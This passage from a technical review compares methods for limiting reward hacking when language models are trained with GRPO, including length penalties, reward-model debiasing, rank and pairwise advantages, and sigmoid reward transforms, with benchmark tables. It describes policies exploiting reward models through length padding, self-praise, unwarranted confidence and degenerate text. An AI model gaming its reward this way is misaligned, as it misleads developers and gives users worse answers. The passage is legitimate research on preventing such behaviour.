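| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| Plain GRPO | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |

Below 0.33, answers get longer without getting more accurate. Above it, accuracy drops, and at 1.00 the model does slightly worse on the MATH problems than before training (83.9%).

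### Results on chat

On chat, the method prevented nearly all of the growth in length without lowering measured quality. Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, about half the length under plain GRPO and seven tokens more than before training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.8%, slightly above plain GRPO's. Qwen3-4B matched plain GRPO on Arena-Hard (85.9) with answers averaging 1,377 tokens, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 44.1%, about 10 points higher than plain GRPO's.

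The chat runs used an α of only 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in mathematics. With this α, an answer of twice the average length gets about 0.13% less reward than an equally good one of average length. The sigmoid may explain why such a small penalty was enough, because it compresses the differences between high scores. When two answers lead the reference by 7 and 8 raw points, their rewards are 0.9991 and 0.9997, and doubling the better one's length would lower its reward by more than that difference. Length would therefore matter little early in training and a great deal later. This fits Li and colleagues' observation that answers first grew longer, then shortened as the reward levelled off.

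Another variant penalized length only when the reward passed a threshold. Every threshold tested gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO, and answers became shorter than the original model's.

### NVIDIA's additive version

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using an additive scheme in preference training. The policy wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a language model trained as a judge compared them in pairs and scored each from 1 to 5. Responses grew quickly, but mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. Because the judge never saw that reasoning, NVIDIA did not consider the growth reward hacking, and a length-debiased judge would not have prevented it.

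NVIDIA's Group Relative Length Control weights the reasoning and the final answer separately by length. For each part, the shortest in the group gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between. NVIDIA subtracted the group's mean weight, multiplied the result by 0.5, and added it to the response's score. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest final answer each got another 0.5 if their original scores were in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

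The weights depend on rank within the group's range of lengths, so final answers of 500 and 510 tokens would differ by half a point if they were the shortest and longest. Li and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier method by Arora and Zanette, which divides length differences by their standard deviation. On easy questions, where lengths hardly vary, it severely penalized a few extra tokens. One run with this method solved 60.5% of the 500 MATH problems using 1,265 tokens on average, while rescaling by mean length raised this to 88.7% using 2,405 tokens.

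### Letting quality decide the sign

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, retested both methods and found a larger loss of quality. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts with the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. They compared each method with a run without length control, measuring how much shorter the answers were and how much of that run's average gain on three benchmarks remained.

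| Method | Qwen3-4B: shorter by | Qwen3-4B: gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: shorter by | GLM-4.7-Flash: gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 32.9% | 75.5% | 33.6% | 70.2% |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 31.6% | 74.9% | 31.5% | 68.3% |
| Weng and colleagues | 32.4% | 102.0% | 31.9% | 98.4% |

On Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues' method kept 94.1% of the gain at α = 0.1 but 45.4% at α = 0.6. The calibration condition held in at least 99.9% of groups at every value of α, so meeting it does not guarantee quality.

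The retest doesn't refute the original chat results, though. Its smallest α was 75 times the one in Li and colleagues' chat runs. It also replaced the reference answer with the group's median score, so answers near the middle of every group got a reward of about 0.5, whether they were good or bad. This removed the information meant to make the penalty gentler on weak answers. The reported lengths also include the policies' written reasoning.

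Weng and colleagues trace part of the loss to advantages that change sign. When they applied the rescaling with α = 0.3 to stored answers, 5.1% of the advantages from the learned reward model flipped. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, only 0.1% flipped. Setting each flipped advantage to zero during training kept 86.8% of the gain instead of 75.5%, with answers of about the same length. Their runs didn't divide by σ, as standard GRPO does. The division can't change an advantage's sign, but it would enlarge the flipped advantages in groups whose scores are nearly tied.

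Their own method computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus to answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average such answer. In the table of four answers, only the 600-token answer qualifies. With their settings and standard GRPO normalization, its advantage would rise from 0.45 to 0.72, and the other three would stay the same. The 100-token answer remains discouraged in both groups. The bonus depends on score differences, so the method needs no zero point. The bonus also shrinks when the positive-advantage answers differ clearly in quality. When the bonus had a fixed strength instead, the policy kept only 82.0% of the gain.

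The averages in this comparison hide losses on individual skills. Without length control, Qwen3-4B's creative writing score rose from 16.5 to 48.2, but its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 29.2 to 26.9. With the new method, creative writing reached 50.5 and IFBench fell to 26.0. GLM-4.7-Flash lost 13 points on IFBench even without length control. A model can therefore keep 102% of the average gain and still get worse at some skills, and a length bonus can't undo damage that the reward model itself causes.

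### Removing the bias from the reward model

Shaping the reward treats long answers the same whether the extra text is padding or substance. ODIN instead corrects the reward model before training starts by giving it two outputs, one meant to capture the effect of length and one meant to score quality without it. Other researchers leave the model as it is and subtract an estimate of the length effect from its scores. If that estimate is a fixed number of points per token, the result is an additive penalty with λ set by the measured bias instead of a target length.

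Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, doubted that length affects reward linearly. They trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict its reward from an answer's length alone. They then alternated between updating the network and the reward model every eight steps. The reward model was trained to keep predicting human choices while becoming uncorrelated with the network's output. The fitted curve rose almost linearly for short answers and flattened for longer ones, sometimes dipping at the end, so a constant penalty per token would overcorrect in the flat part.

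The corrected reward model became more accurate on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and less accurate on the rest. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy had come from a shortcut, favoring longer answers. That is plausible, but some long answers presumably won because they contained more information, and a model trained to ignore length may also give less credit for that information. Length-controlled win rates improved when Zhao and colleagues used the corrected model to pick the best of eight answers or to relabel data for DPO, but they didn't train with PPO or GRPO.

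GRPO needs a length correction that works within each prompt. Huang and colleagues' correction failed to do this on chat prompts, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that it also failed on mathematics. On GSM8K, the average size of the correlation between score and length rose from 0.076 to 0.096 after the correction. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

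Fein and colleagues' correction to the reward models' internal representations did better. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen by the corrected model beat those chosen by the original for four of the five reward models, with length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. The exception was again AllenAI-Llama-8B (46.2%), the only one of the five that originally favoured shorter chat answers.

### When the pressure moves elsewhere

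Even an accurate length correction leaves the reward model's other biases in place. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a policy prevented from gaining reward through length will gain it in another way, such as by sounding certain. They call this reward bias substitution.

GRPO's division by σ could add to the effect. Suppose four equally good answers differ in score only because of length and confidence, which vary independently with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The group's σ is then 0.05, and confidence contributes 0.8 to a typical advantage. Removing the length bias lowers σ to 0.04 and raises that contribution to 1.0, so confidence determines the whole update even though the bias toward it hasn't changed.

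Lamparth and colleagues tested substitution with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps on the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, sampling four answers per prompt with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran four seeds at each setting. They then asked the trained policies trivia questions and had them state their confidence in each answer.

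| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident while getting more answers wrong, and its stated confidence predicted less accurately which answers were right. None of this happened when training without a penalty. There was no clear trend in how often the policy abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back.

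The drop in trivia accuracy is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm that a multiple-choice benchmark misses. The evidence that optimization shifted from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model had started to reward confidence more in the policy's answers. They point out that shortening answers removes hedges, which reward models tend to penalize anyway. This could explain the rise in confidence, but accuracy could have fallen simply because the penalty removed useful text.

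The experiment also had little length inflation to correct. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and without a penalty they grew by 12 tokens on average. Both penalties made answers shorter than the original model's, whereas Li and colleagues brought Qwen3-8B's answers back to about their original length. The trivia result varied between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% at the larger penalty.

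Lamparth and colleagues also prove that substitution can't be detected from scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set with four starting policies, which differ in whether their longer answers tend to be better and whether they tend to sound more confident. Discouraging length lowers quality if longer answers tend to be better and raises it if they tend to be worse, but the test scores are the same in every case. Developers therefore have to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use it to select among a policy's answers, and then measure correctness and several biases in the resulting answers.

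None of the 30 published corrections surveyed by Lamparth et al. came with all of that evidence. Li et al. and Weng et al. evaluated trained policies, which provides stronger evidence than a reward model benchmark. But their chat evaluations covered quality scores and length, so a policy that replaced padding with unwarranted confidence could still have scored well.

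## Does using only ranks or pairwise wins reduce exploitation?

Length control corrects one known bias in the scores, whereas a rank transform discards the distances between scores and keeps only the order of the answers in a group. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that this suits a reward model fitted to comparisons. The labellers said which of two answers was better but not by how much, so the model's ranking of answers should be more reliable than the differences between its scores.

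A Bradley–Terry model learns margins as well as order, since a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about a 73% probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred. But those margins can be too large or too small on answers unlike the training data. Converting rewards to ranks removes any distortion that preserves their order, whereas dividing by the group's standard deviation σ removes only uniform scaling. Neither method corrects the order when the reward model gets it wrong.

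The order is also least reliable when scores are close. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that leads by 0.01 has only a 50.25% chance of being preferred. This weakens Choi and colleagues' case for amplifying small differences in score, which depends on the order being reliable.

### Evenly spaced advantages

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) keeps GRPO's objective and changes only the advantage. If ρ is an answer's rank in its group, with 1 for the highest score, then

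A = 2 − 4(ρ − 1) / (G − 1)

The best answer gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The table compares this with GRPO in three groups of eight answers. One group has an outlier, one has near-ties, and one has four good answers and four bad ones, with hardly any difference within each half.

| Rank | GOPO advantage | Outlier group: score | GRPO advantage | Near-tie group: score | GRPO advantage | Split group: score | GRPO advantage |
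|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.64 | 3.07 | 1.53 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 3 | −0.33 | 3.06 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 2.5 | −0.35 | 3.05 | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 2 | −0.36 | 3.04 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 1.5 | −0.38 | 3.03 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.98 |
| 6 | −0.86 | 1 | −0.39 | 3.02 | −0.65 | 0.02 | −0.99 |
| 7 | −1.43 | 0.5 | −0.41 | 3.01 | −1.09 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
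| 8 | −2.00 | 0 | −0.42 | 3.00 | −1.53 | 0.00 | −1.01 |

Ranks help most in the outlier group. If the score of 100 is a mistake, both methods still reinforce that answer the most. But GRPO barely distinguishes the remaining seven, while GOPO keeps a gap of 3.43 between the best and worst of them.

Ranks don't help in the near-tie group. When scores are evenly spaced, GOPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by a constant (1.31 for eight answers), so a length bias that decides the order of near-ties has the same effect on the direction of the update under both methods.

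In the split group, the scores of the best and worst of the four good answers differ by only 0.03 points. Their advantages also differ by 0.03 under GRPO, but by 1.71 under GOPO because it uses ranks. A slight stylistic bias can then shape GOPO's update even when the group also contains a clear difference in quality.

### Larger updates and faster drift

GRPO's squared advantages average 1 in every group whose scores differ. To find the same average for GOPO, note that the ranks 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12 and that each step in rank is worth 4/(G − 1). The average is therefore

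(G² − 1)/12 · 16/(G − 1)² = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

This average is 2.22 for groups of 4 answers, 1.71 for groups of 8 and 1.38 for groups of 64, and it never falls below 4/3. Choi and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the gradient's random part is proportional to this average, assuming the answers' contributions to the gradient are uncorrelated once the advantages are fixed. With eight answers, the variance of GOPO's gradient noise is therefore 1.71 times that of GRPO's.

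For a small plain gradient step, the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one grows with the square of the step's length. Choi and colleagues use this to explain why KL rose faster under GOPO in their summarization runs.

The average squared advantage is 1.71 because the endpoints are 2 and −2, not because the method uses ranks. With endpoints of 1.53 and −1.53, it would be 1 in a group of eight, as in GRPO. AdamW would cancel much of a uniform difference in scale, but not its effect on a KL penalty in the loss, because advantages 1.31 times as large make the same β about 24% weaker relative to the reward.

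Choi and colleagues also expect ranks to be more robust in large groups, because GOPO's advantages can't exceed 2. GRPO's advantages can reach √(G − 1) in a group of G answers, which is more than 2 when G is above five. But limiting each answer's advantage doesn't make the whole update less noisy, because GOPO's average squared advantage is larger than GRPO's at every group size.

### Summarization and chat

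Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with both methods. Each step used 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt. A Skywork reward model scored the answers, except in the smallest model's chat runs, which used a different open reward model. They trained the smallest model for 500 steps and stopped training the larger ones once the GOPO policy had diverged as far from its starting point as the smallest model had by step 500, which took roughly half as many steps.

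GOPO had a higher proxy reward than GRPO throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. GPT-5 also compared the two policies' answers at matching steps. It picked a winner on each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the policy that won a majority of these criteria won the comparison. The table gives GOPO's win rate against GRPO, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

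| Policy | Task | First three checkpoints | Last three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Summarization | 54% | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chat | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | Summarization | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | Chat | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | Summarization | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 52% | 54% |

GOPO's lead is modest. It is clearer in summarization than in chat, where many individual results were close to 50%. For the 4-billion-parameter summarizer, the lead disappeared by the end of training. In a separate run on instruction following, the smallest model's best GOPO checkpoint came earlier in training than its best GRPO checkpoint and scored higher on IFEval.

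### Better learning or faster exploitation?

A higher proxy reward could come from learning faster or from exploiting the reward model faster. Choi and colleagues help separate the two by comparing the final GRPO policy with the GOPO checkpoint from the step at which GOPO matched GRPO's best held-out reward, about halfway through training. The GOPO checkpoint won between 50% and 53% of the time in the five comparisons they report.

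At equal proxy reward, the two policies were about equally good. GOPO seems to have followed nearly the same curve of quality against proxy reward in about half as many steps. Fewer steps can lower training costs, but this result is little evidence that using ranks gives higher quality at the same reward. There is also no sign that using ranks made exploitation worse.

The runs can't show whether either policy passed its peak, because GPT-5 compared GOPO only with GRPO, not with the starting model, and there was no gold score. If both policies had been getting worse, GOPO could still have won more than half of the comparisons by declining more slowly.

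The runs may well have been long enough to reach a peak. The 500-step runs used 64,000 prompts, while Fu and colleagues' Llama policy began to decline under GRPO after about 1,700 prompts, although with different training settings. If GOPO follows the same curve as GRPO but faster, a developer who switches to it would also have to stop training sooner.

### Ranks with a correctness check

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) compared GOPO and GRPO on mathematics, using a learned process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution instead of just the final answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.1% on seven benchmarks with GOPO's ranks and 36.4% with GRPO's normalization. When the reward was a right-or-wrong check, ranks scored slightly lower, at 36.0% against 37.4%. Each result comes from one random seed, so these differences could be chance.

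GOPO's formula gives every answer its own rank, even when rewards are tied. With right-or-wrong rewards, eight correct answers would get advantages from 2 down to −2 in an arbitrary order. Pronesti and colleagues avoid this by giving tied answers the average of their ranks.

The paper's own method, G3PO, ranks answers by correctness first and uses the process score only to order answers with the same outcome, so a wrong answer can never get a higher advantage than a correct one. G3PO averaged 42.1% on the same benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for GRPO with the best weighted sum of the two rewards.

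Pronesti and colleagues then trained for three times the usual number of steps to see whether the policies would exploit the process score. In this test, GRPO's reward was the sum of correctness and the process score.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy on MATH | Average process score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
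| G3PO | Standard | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

The process score and answer length rose under both methods while accuracy fell, so using ranks did not prevent overoptimization. G3PO lost less accuracy, but its correctness check is a more likely reason than its use of ranks.

That check has no effect when every answer in a group is correct, so G3PO ranks the whole group by process score, as GOPO would. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time produces an all-correct group of eight 66% of the time, so on easy problems most updates would depend on the learned score alone.

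The same experiments show that larger advantages don't always mean more drift. G3PO had a larger median gradient than GRPO (0.27 compared with 0.22) but a slightly smaller final KL divergence (0.016 compared with 0.018). GOPO, trained on the process score, ended with a KL divergence of 0.024. G3PO's gradient also never rose above twice its median, whereas GRPO's peaked at almost five times its median.

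Ranks did worse in medical training. A GOPO policy trained on a medical process score and a format check scored 19.1% on open-ended questions graded against rubrics, compared with 45.4% for a GRPO policy trained on correctness and format. The two policies were trained on different rewards, so ranks may not have caused the gap, but using ranks evidently didn't make the learned score safe to train on without a correctness check.

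### Win rates among generated images

Pairwise comparison also removes margins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *Pref-GRPO* after they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score one picture at a time and saw reward hacking. With UnifiedReward, scores rose while the pictures drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, colors became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160.

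Wang and colleagues blame the division by σ in groups with nearly tied scores, which they say creates an "illusory advantage". As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's and that the policy trained on HPSv2 failed sooner.

In Pref-GRPO, a model compares the pictures in a group two at a time. Each picture's reward is its win rate,

w = number of other pictures it beats / (G − 1)

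and GRPO normalizes these win rates in the usual way. A picture that beats five of the other seven therefore has a reward of 0.71, whatever the margins.

Pref-GRPO changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it, so Wang and colleagues ran a control that changed only the form. They scored the images with UnifiedReward as before, but trained on each image's win rate, the share of other images in its group that it outscored. The drift to dark images shrank substantially. The table shows the effect on two tests of how well images match their prompts.

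| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |

The control is good evidence that the form of the reward affects exploitation, but the form explains little of the gain in benchmark scores. On UniGenBench, converting scores into win rates added 0.7 points, while switching to a model that compares pictures directly added another 5.1.

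It is less clear why the conversion helped, since GRPO still divides by σ. If no scores tie, the win rates are evenly spaced from 1 to 0, so they are ranks on a different scale. For eight pictures, the standard deviation of the win rates is then always 0.33, so GRPO never divides by a number close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to this larger spread.

That explanation is incomplete, because converting scores to win rates already amplifies small score differences. Two pictures whose scores differ by 0.001 can have win rates that differ by 1/7. A group of pictures with nearly equal scores therefore still produces a full-size update.

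Win rates change how the update is divided among the pictures. The top picture's advantage can't exceed 1.53, compared with 2.65 for raw scores, and a larger lead doesn't increase it. If a few dark pictures scored far above the rest of their groups, win rates would have weakened the push toward them. This would explain the result, but the control doesn't test it.

Direct comparisons can behave differently, because the model may not order near-equal pictures consistently. If it chose at random in every pair, the win rates of eight pictures would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19. GRPO would still scale these differences up to full-size advantages, but the random errors would mostly cancel over many groups.

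Wang and colleagues tested robustness by randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random reversals move every picture's expected win rate toward one half without changing the expected order, so this test provides little evidence about robustness to systematic bias.

### Judging translations together

A reward model can also compare the whole group at once. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to take a source text and up to four translations, write a comparison, rank the translations and score each one. In one of their examples, a Chinese menu advertised a discount to 75% of the normal price. DeepSeek-R1 gave full marks to both "75% off" and "25% off" when it judged them separately, but caught the error in "75% off" when it compared them.

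Judging translations one at a time also produced many tied top scores, which give GRPO no signal. Across seven test sets, DeepSeek-R1 gave the maximum score to 19–47% of translations when it judged them this way, and to 3–13% when it compared them.

Yang and colleagues compared three reward models, all trained on Chinese–English data. The last two columns give another language model's ratings, out of 100, of two policies' translations from English into seven other languages. One policy reasoned before translating and the other translated directly.

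| Reward model | Ranking accuracy, all tests | Ranking accuracy, difficult phrases | Reasoning policy | Direct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | – | 65.7 | 75.3 |
| Bradley–Terry | 62.1% | 58.8% | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Written judgment, one translation at a time | 48.6% | 38.4% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| GRRM | 64.4% | 73.9% | 83.9 | 78.9 |

When trained with rewards from the Bradley–Terry model or the one-at-a-time judge, the reasoning policies tended to answer in English when the task called for another language. GRRM prevented this. The one-at-a-time judge is the closer control because it was the same size as GRRM and also reasoned in writing. But the Bradley–Terry model worked nearly as well as GRRM with the direct policy, so a reward model doesn't have to compare answers to avoid this failure.

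These results are better evidence for comparative judging than for using only ranks. The policies were trained on GRRM's numerical scores, which keep some information about margins, and the runs appear to have left out the division by σ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GRRM can reward the best translation in a group even when all of them are bad.

### One sampled answer as the opponent

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise judgments without comparing every pair. Its judge is a language model that critiques two pieces of writing and scores each from 0 to 10. For each prompt, the training algorithm picks one of the policy's answers at random as the opponent. An answer gets an advantage of 1 if it beats the opponent and −1 otherwise, with no normalization.

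An answer's advantage, averaged over all possible opponents, is twice the share of the group it beats, minus 1. The method therefore gives a noisy estimate of the win rate with little computation. If the opponent is unusually good or bad, almost every answer gets the same advantage, so the algorithm discards lopsided groups. With 16 answers, it drops any group in which at least 13 have the same result.

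Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way and compared it with standard GRPO using a reward model that scores each answer separately. They measured quality partly with a held-out reward model, whose scores agreed well with human ratings. They also measured how much of each answer explained or praised the policy's own work.

| Training | WritingBench | Held-out reward model | Average length | Length of self-explanation |
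|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| GRPO with separate scores | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Pairwise judge with a sampled opponent | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |

The GRPO policy scored highest on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, even though its answers had degenerated into largely unreadable text. The held-out reward model gave a more plausible result, and without it the pairwise method would have looked worse than GRPO.

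The difference was smaller when training started from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. People compared the two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the pairwise one 28 times and the GRPO one 18 times, with 120 ties. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The pairwise judge was also less accurate than the separate scorer. It agreed with human choices on 57.5% of creative writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday writing pairs, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the scorer. More reliable ordering therefore can't explain the better policy, at least on the answers in those tests. The judge's errors may have been harder to exploit, but the advantages and the filtering of groups also changed, and Jia and colleagues didn't test these changes separately.

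### Cost, cycles and position bias

Comparing every pair gets expensive as groups grow. The table counts the judgments needed for one prompt.

| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 8 | 16 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |
| One sampled opponent | 7 | 15 |
| One joint ranking | 1 | 1 |

The extra time can be manageable, because a server can process many comparisons in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured 7 seconds per training step for win rates with groups of 8 and 22 seconds with groups of 16, compared with 3 and 5 seconds for separate scores. A joint ranking needs only one judgment, but the model must read every answer and write a long comparison. GRRM was trained on groups of two to four answers, and its accuracy may fall in much larger groups.

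Pairwise judgments can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer then has one win, so win rates treat the three as equal. If the answers are instead compared with a single opponent drawn at random, the result depends on which answer is drawn. Drawing A reinforces C and discourages B, although these effects cancel on average when each answer is equally likely to be drawn. A joint ranking avoids cycles by forcing the answers into one order, even if no order is justified.

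Jia and colleagues argue that turning pairwise preferences into a consistent ranking would require an additional model that scores each answer separately. Counting wins, as Pref-GRPO does, is simpler, but it takes more comparisons and can leave ties.

Judges may also favor an answer because of where it appears. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce training examples for their judge, Claude scored the first answer higher about 60% of the time. After fine-tuning on a balanced selection of those examples, their own judge favored the second answer. After further training on pairs shown in both orders, it favored each position close to 50% of the time.

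If a developer randomizes the order, position bias mostly adds noise, because no writing style consistently benefits. A fixed order is more harmful with a single opponent. If the opponent always comes second and the judge favors the first answer, most answers get an advantage of 1, and without normalization the excess remains. Training then reinforces most of the sampled answers, regardless of quality.

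## Do bounded reward transforms still work after group normalization?

Unlike a rank transform, which removes the distances between scores, a bounded transform keeps them but passes each score through a function with a ceiling. Raising an already high score therefore adds less and less reward. This works well in PPO, but GRPO divides by the group spread σ, which removes much of the effect.

### A sigmoid of the lead over a reference answer

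The best-tested version is Preference as Reward (PAR), from Fu and colleagues. It compares an answer's score r with the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. A lead of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a lead of 3 gives 0.953 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. Fu and colleagues averaged the reward over ten reference answers per prompt, all from the frozen starting model, but using one worked about as well. Applying a sigmoid to the raw score, with no reference, did much worse. Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary, so without a reference they could start anywhere on the sigmoid.

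Fu and colleagues argue that the reward in PAR should be bounded, because large rewards make PPO's critic hard to train. They also argue that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The policy starts out as a copy of the reference model, so the difference between their rewards starts near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. A curve that rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly led to lower win rates early in training and overoptimization later.

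### Results under PPO

The main comparison trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged the final policies on AlpacaEval.

| Transform | Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.1% |
| Clipping | r, limited to one running standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log of the sigmoid of r minus a high reference score | 47.6% |
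| Min–max scaling | (r − running minimum) / (running maximum − running minimum) | 67.0% |
| PAR | sigmoid of r − r_ref | 70.8% |

A win rate of 0.1% indicates that the policy had broken down by the end of training, so the table mostly measures which transforms prevent a breakdown. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, which makes the choice of stopping point matter less. In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min–max scaling but held up with PAR.

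Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise as the policy's scores rise. A fixed ceiling of 5 points did reduce overoptimization. In the runs with raw scores, clipping or log-sigmoid, the decline began once the proxy reward reached about 6. The PAR and min–max runs never reached that level.

The log-sigmoid comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a reference answer. Their target policy produces each answer in proportion to its original probability times a power of its probability of being good, and a larger exponent favors good answers more strongly. Training with a reverse KL penalty reaches that policy if the reward is the logarithm of the probability of being good. In their example, two answers beat the reference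 with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01.

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid outperformed raw scores in their PPO runs, where they tried several KL coefficients. Fu and colleagues used only one small coefficient, 0.005, which may explain part of the disagreement. The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound. It is nearly linear below the reference, so the critic still has to predict a large negative number for a terrible answer.

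### What division by the group spread undoes

The table applies PAR to groups of four answers, identifying each answer by its lead over the reference. The last column shows the results of subtracting the group mean without dividing by σ, as Dr. GRPO does.

| Leads over the reference | GRPO advantages, raw scores | GRPO advantages, PAR | PAR, mean subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.32, −0.51, 0.51, 1.32 | −0.318, −0.122, 0.122, 0.318 |
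| 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.38, −0.40, 0.49, 1.30 | −0.0009, −0.0003, 0.0003, 0.0008 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.64, 0.04, 0.68, 0.92 | −0.029, 0.001, 0.012, 0.016 |
| 3, 4, 5, 20 | −0.72, −0.57, −0.43, 1.72 | −1.62, 0.00, 0.62, 0.99 | −0.029, 0.000, 0.011, 0.018 |
| −6, −5, −4, −3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.92, −0.68, −0.04, 1.64 | −0.016, −0.012, −0.001, 0.029 |

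The group with leads of 5.0 to 5.3 is on the flat part of the sigmoid, where the rewards differ by less than 0.002. Without division by the group's standard deviation σ, these answers would hardly affect training. But σ is only 0.0006, and dividing by it restores nearly the same advantages as the raw scores would give. If the answers differ only in length, training favors longer answers about as strongly as it would without the sigmoid.

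With leads of 3 to 6, the sigmoid does change the advantages. The gap between the top two answers shrinks from 0.89 to 0.24, so the policy gains less from raising an already very high score. The sigmoid helps more in the outlier group, where the advantage of the answer with a lead of 20 drops from 1.72 to 0.99 and the other three answers remain clearly separated, much as they would with ranks.

These changes depend on the gaps within a group and very little on how far the whole group is above the reference. For large leads x, the sigmoid is approximately 1 − e^−x. Adding 10 points to every lead multiplies all the distances from the mean by e^−10, and dividing by σ cancels that factor. Leads of 13, 14, 15 and 16 therefore give almost the same advantages as 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ceiling no longer slows the run as a whole and changes the advantages only in groups with wide gaps.

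Below the reference, the sigmoid curves the other way and raises the top answer's advantage. When all four answers trail the reference by 3 to 6 points, the best one's advantage rises from 1.34 to 1.64. That would make an exploit spread faster on prompts where the policy is still weak. The log-sigmoid leaves the advantages in this group almost unchanged.

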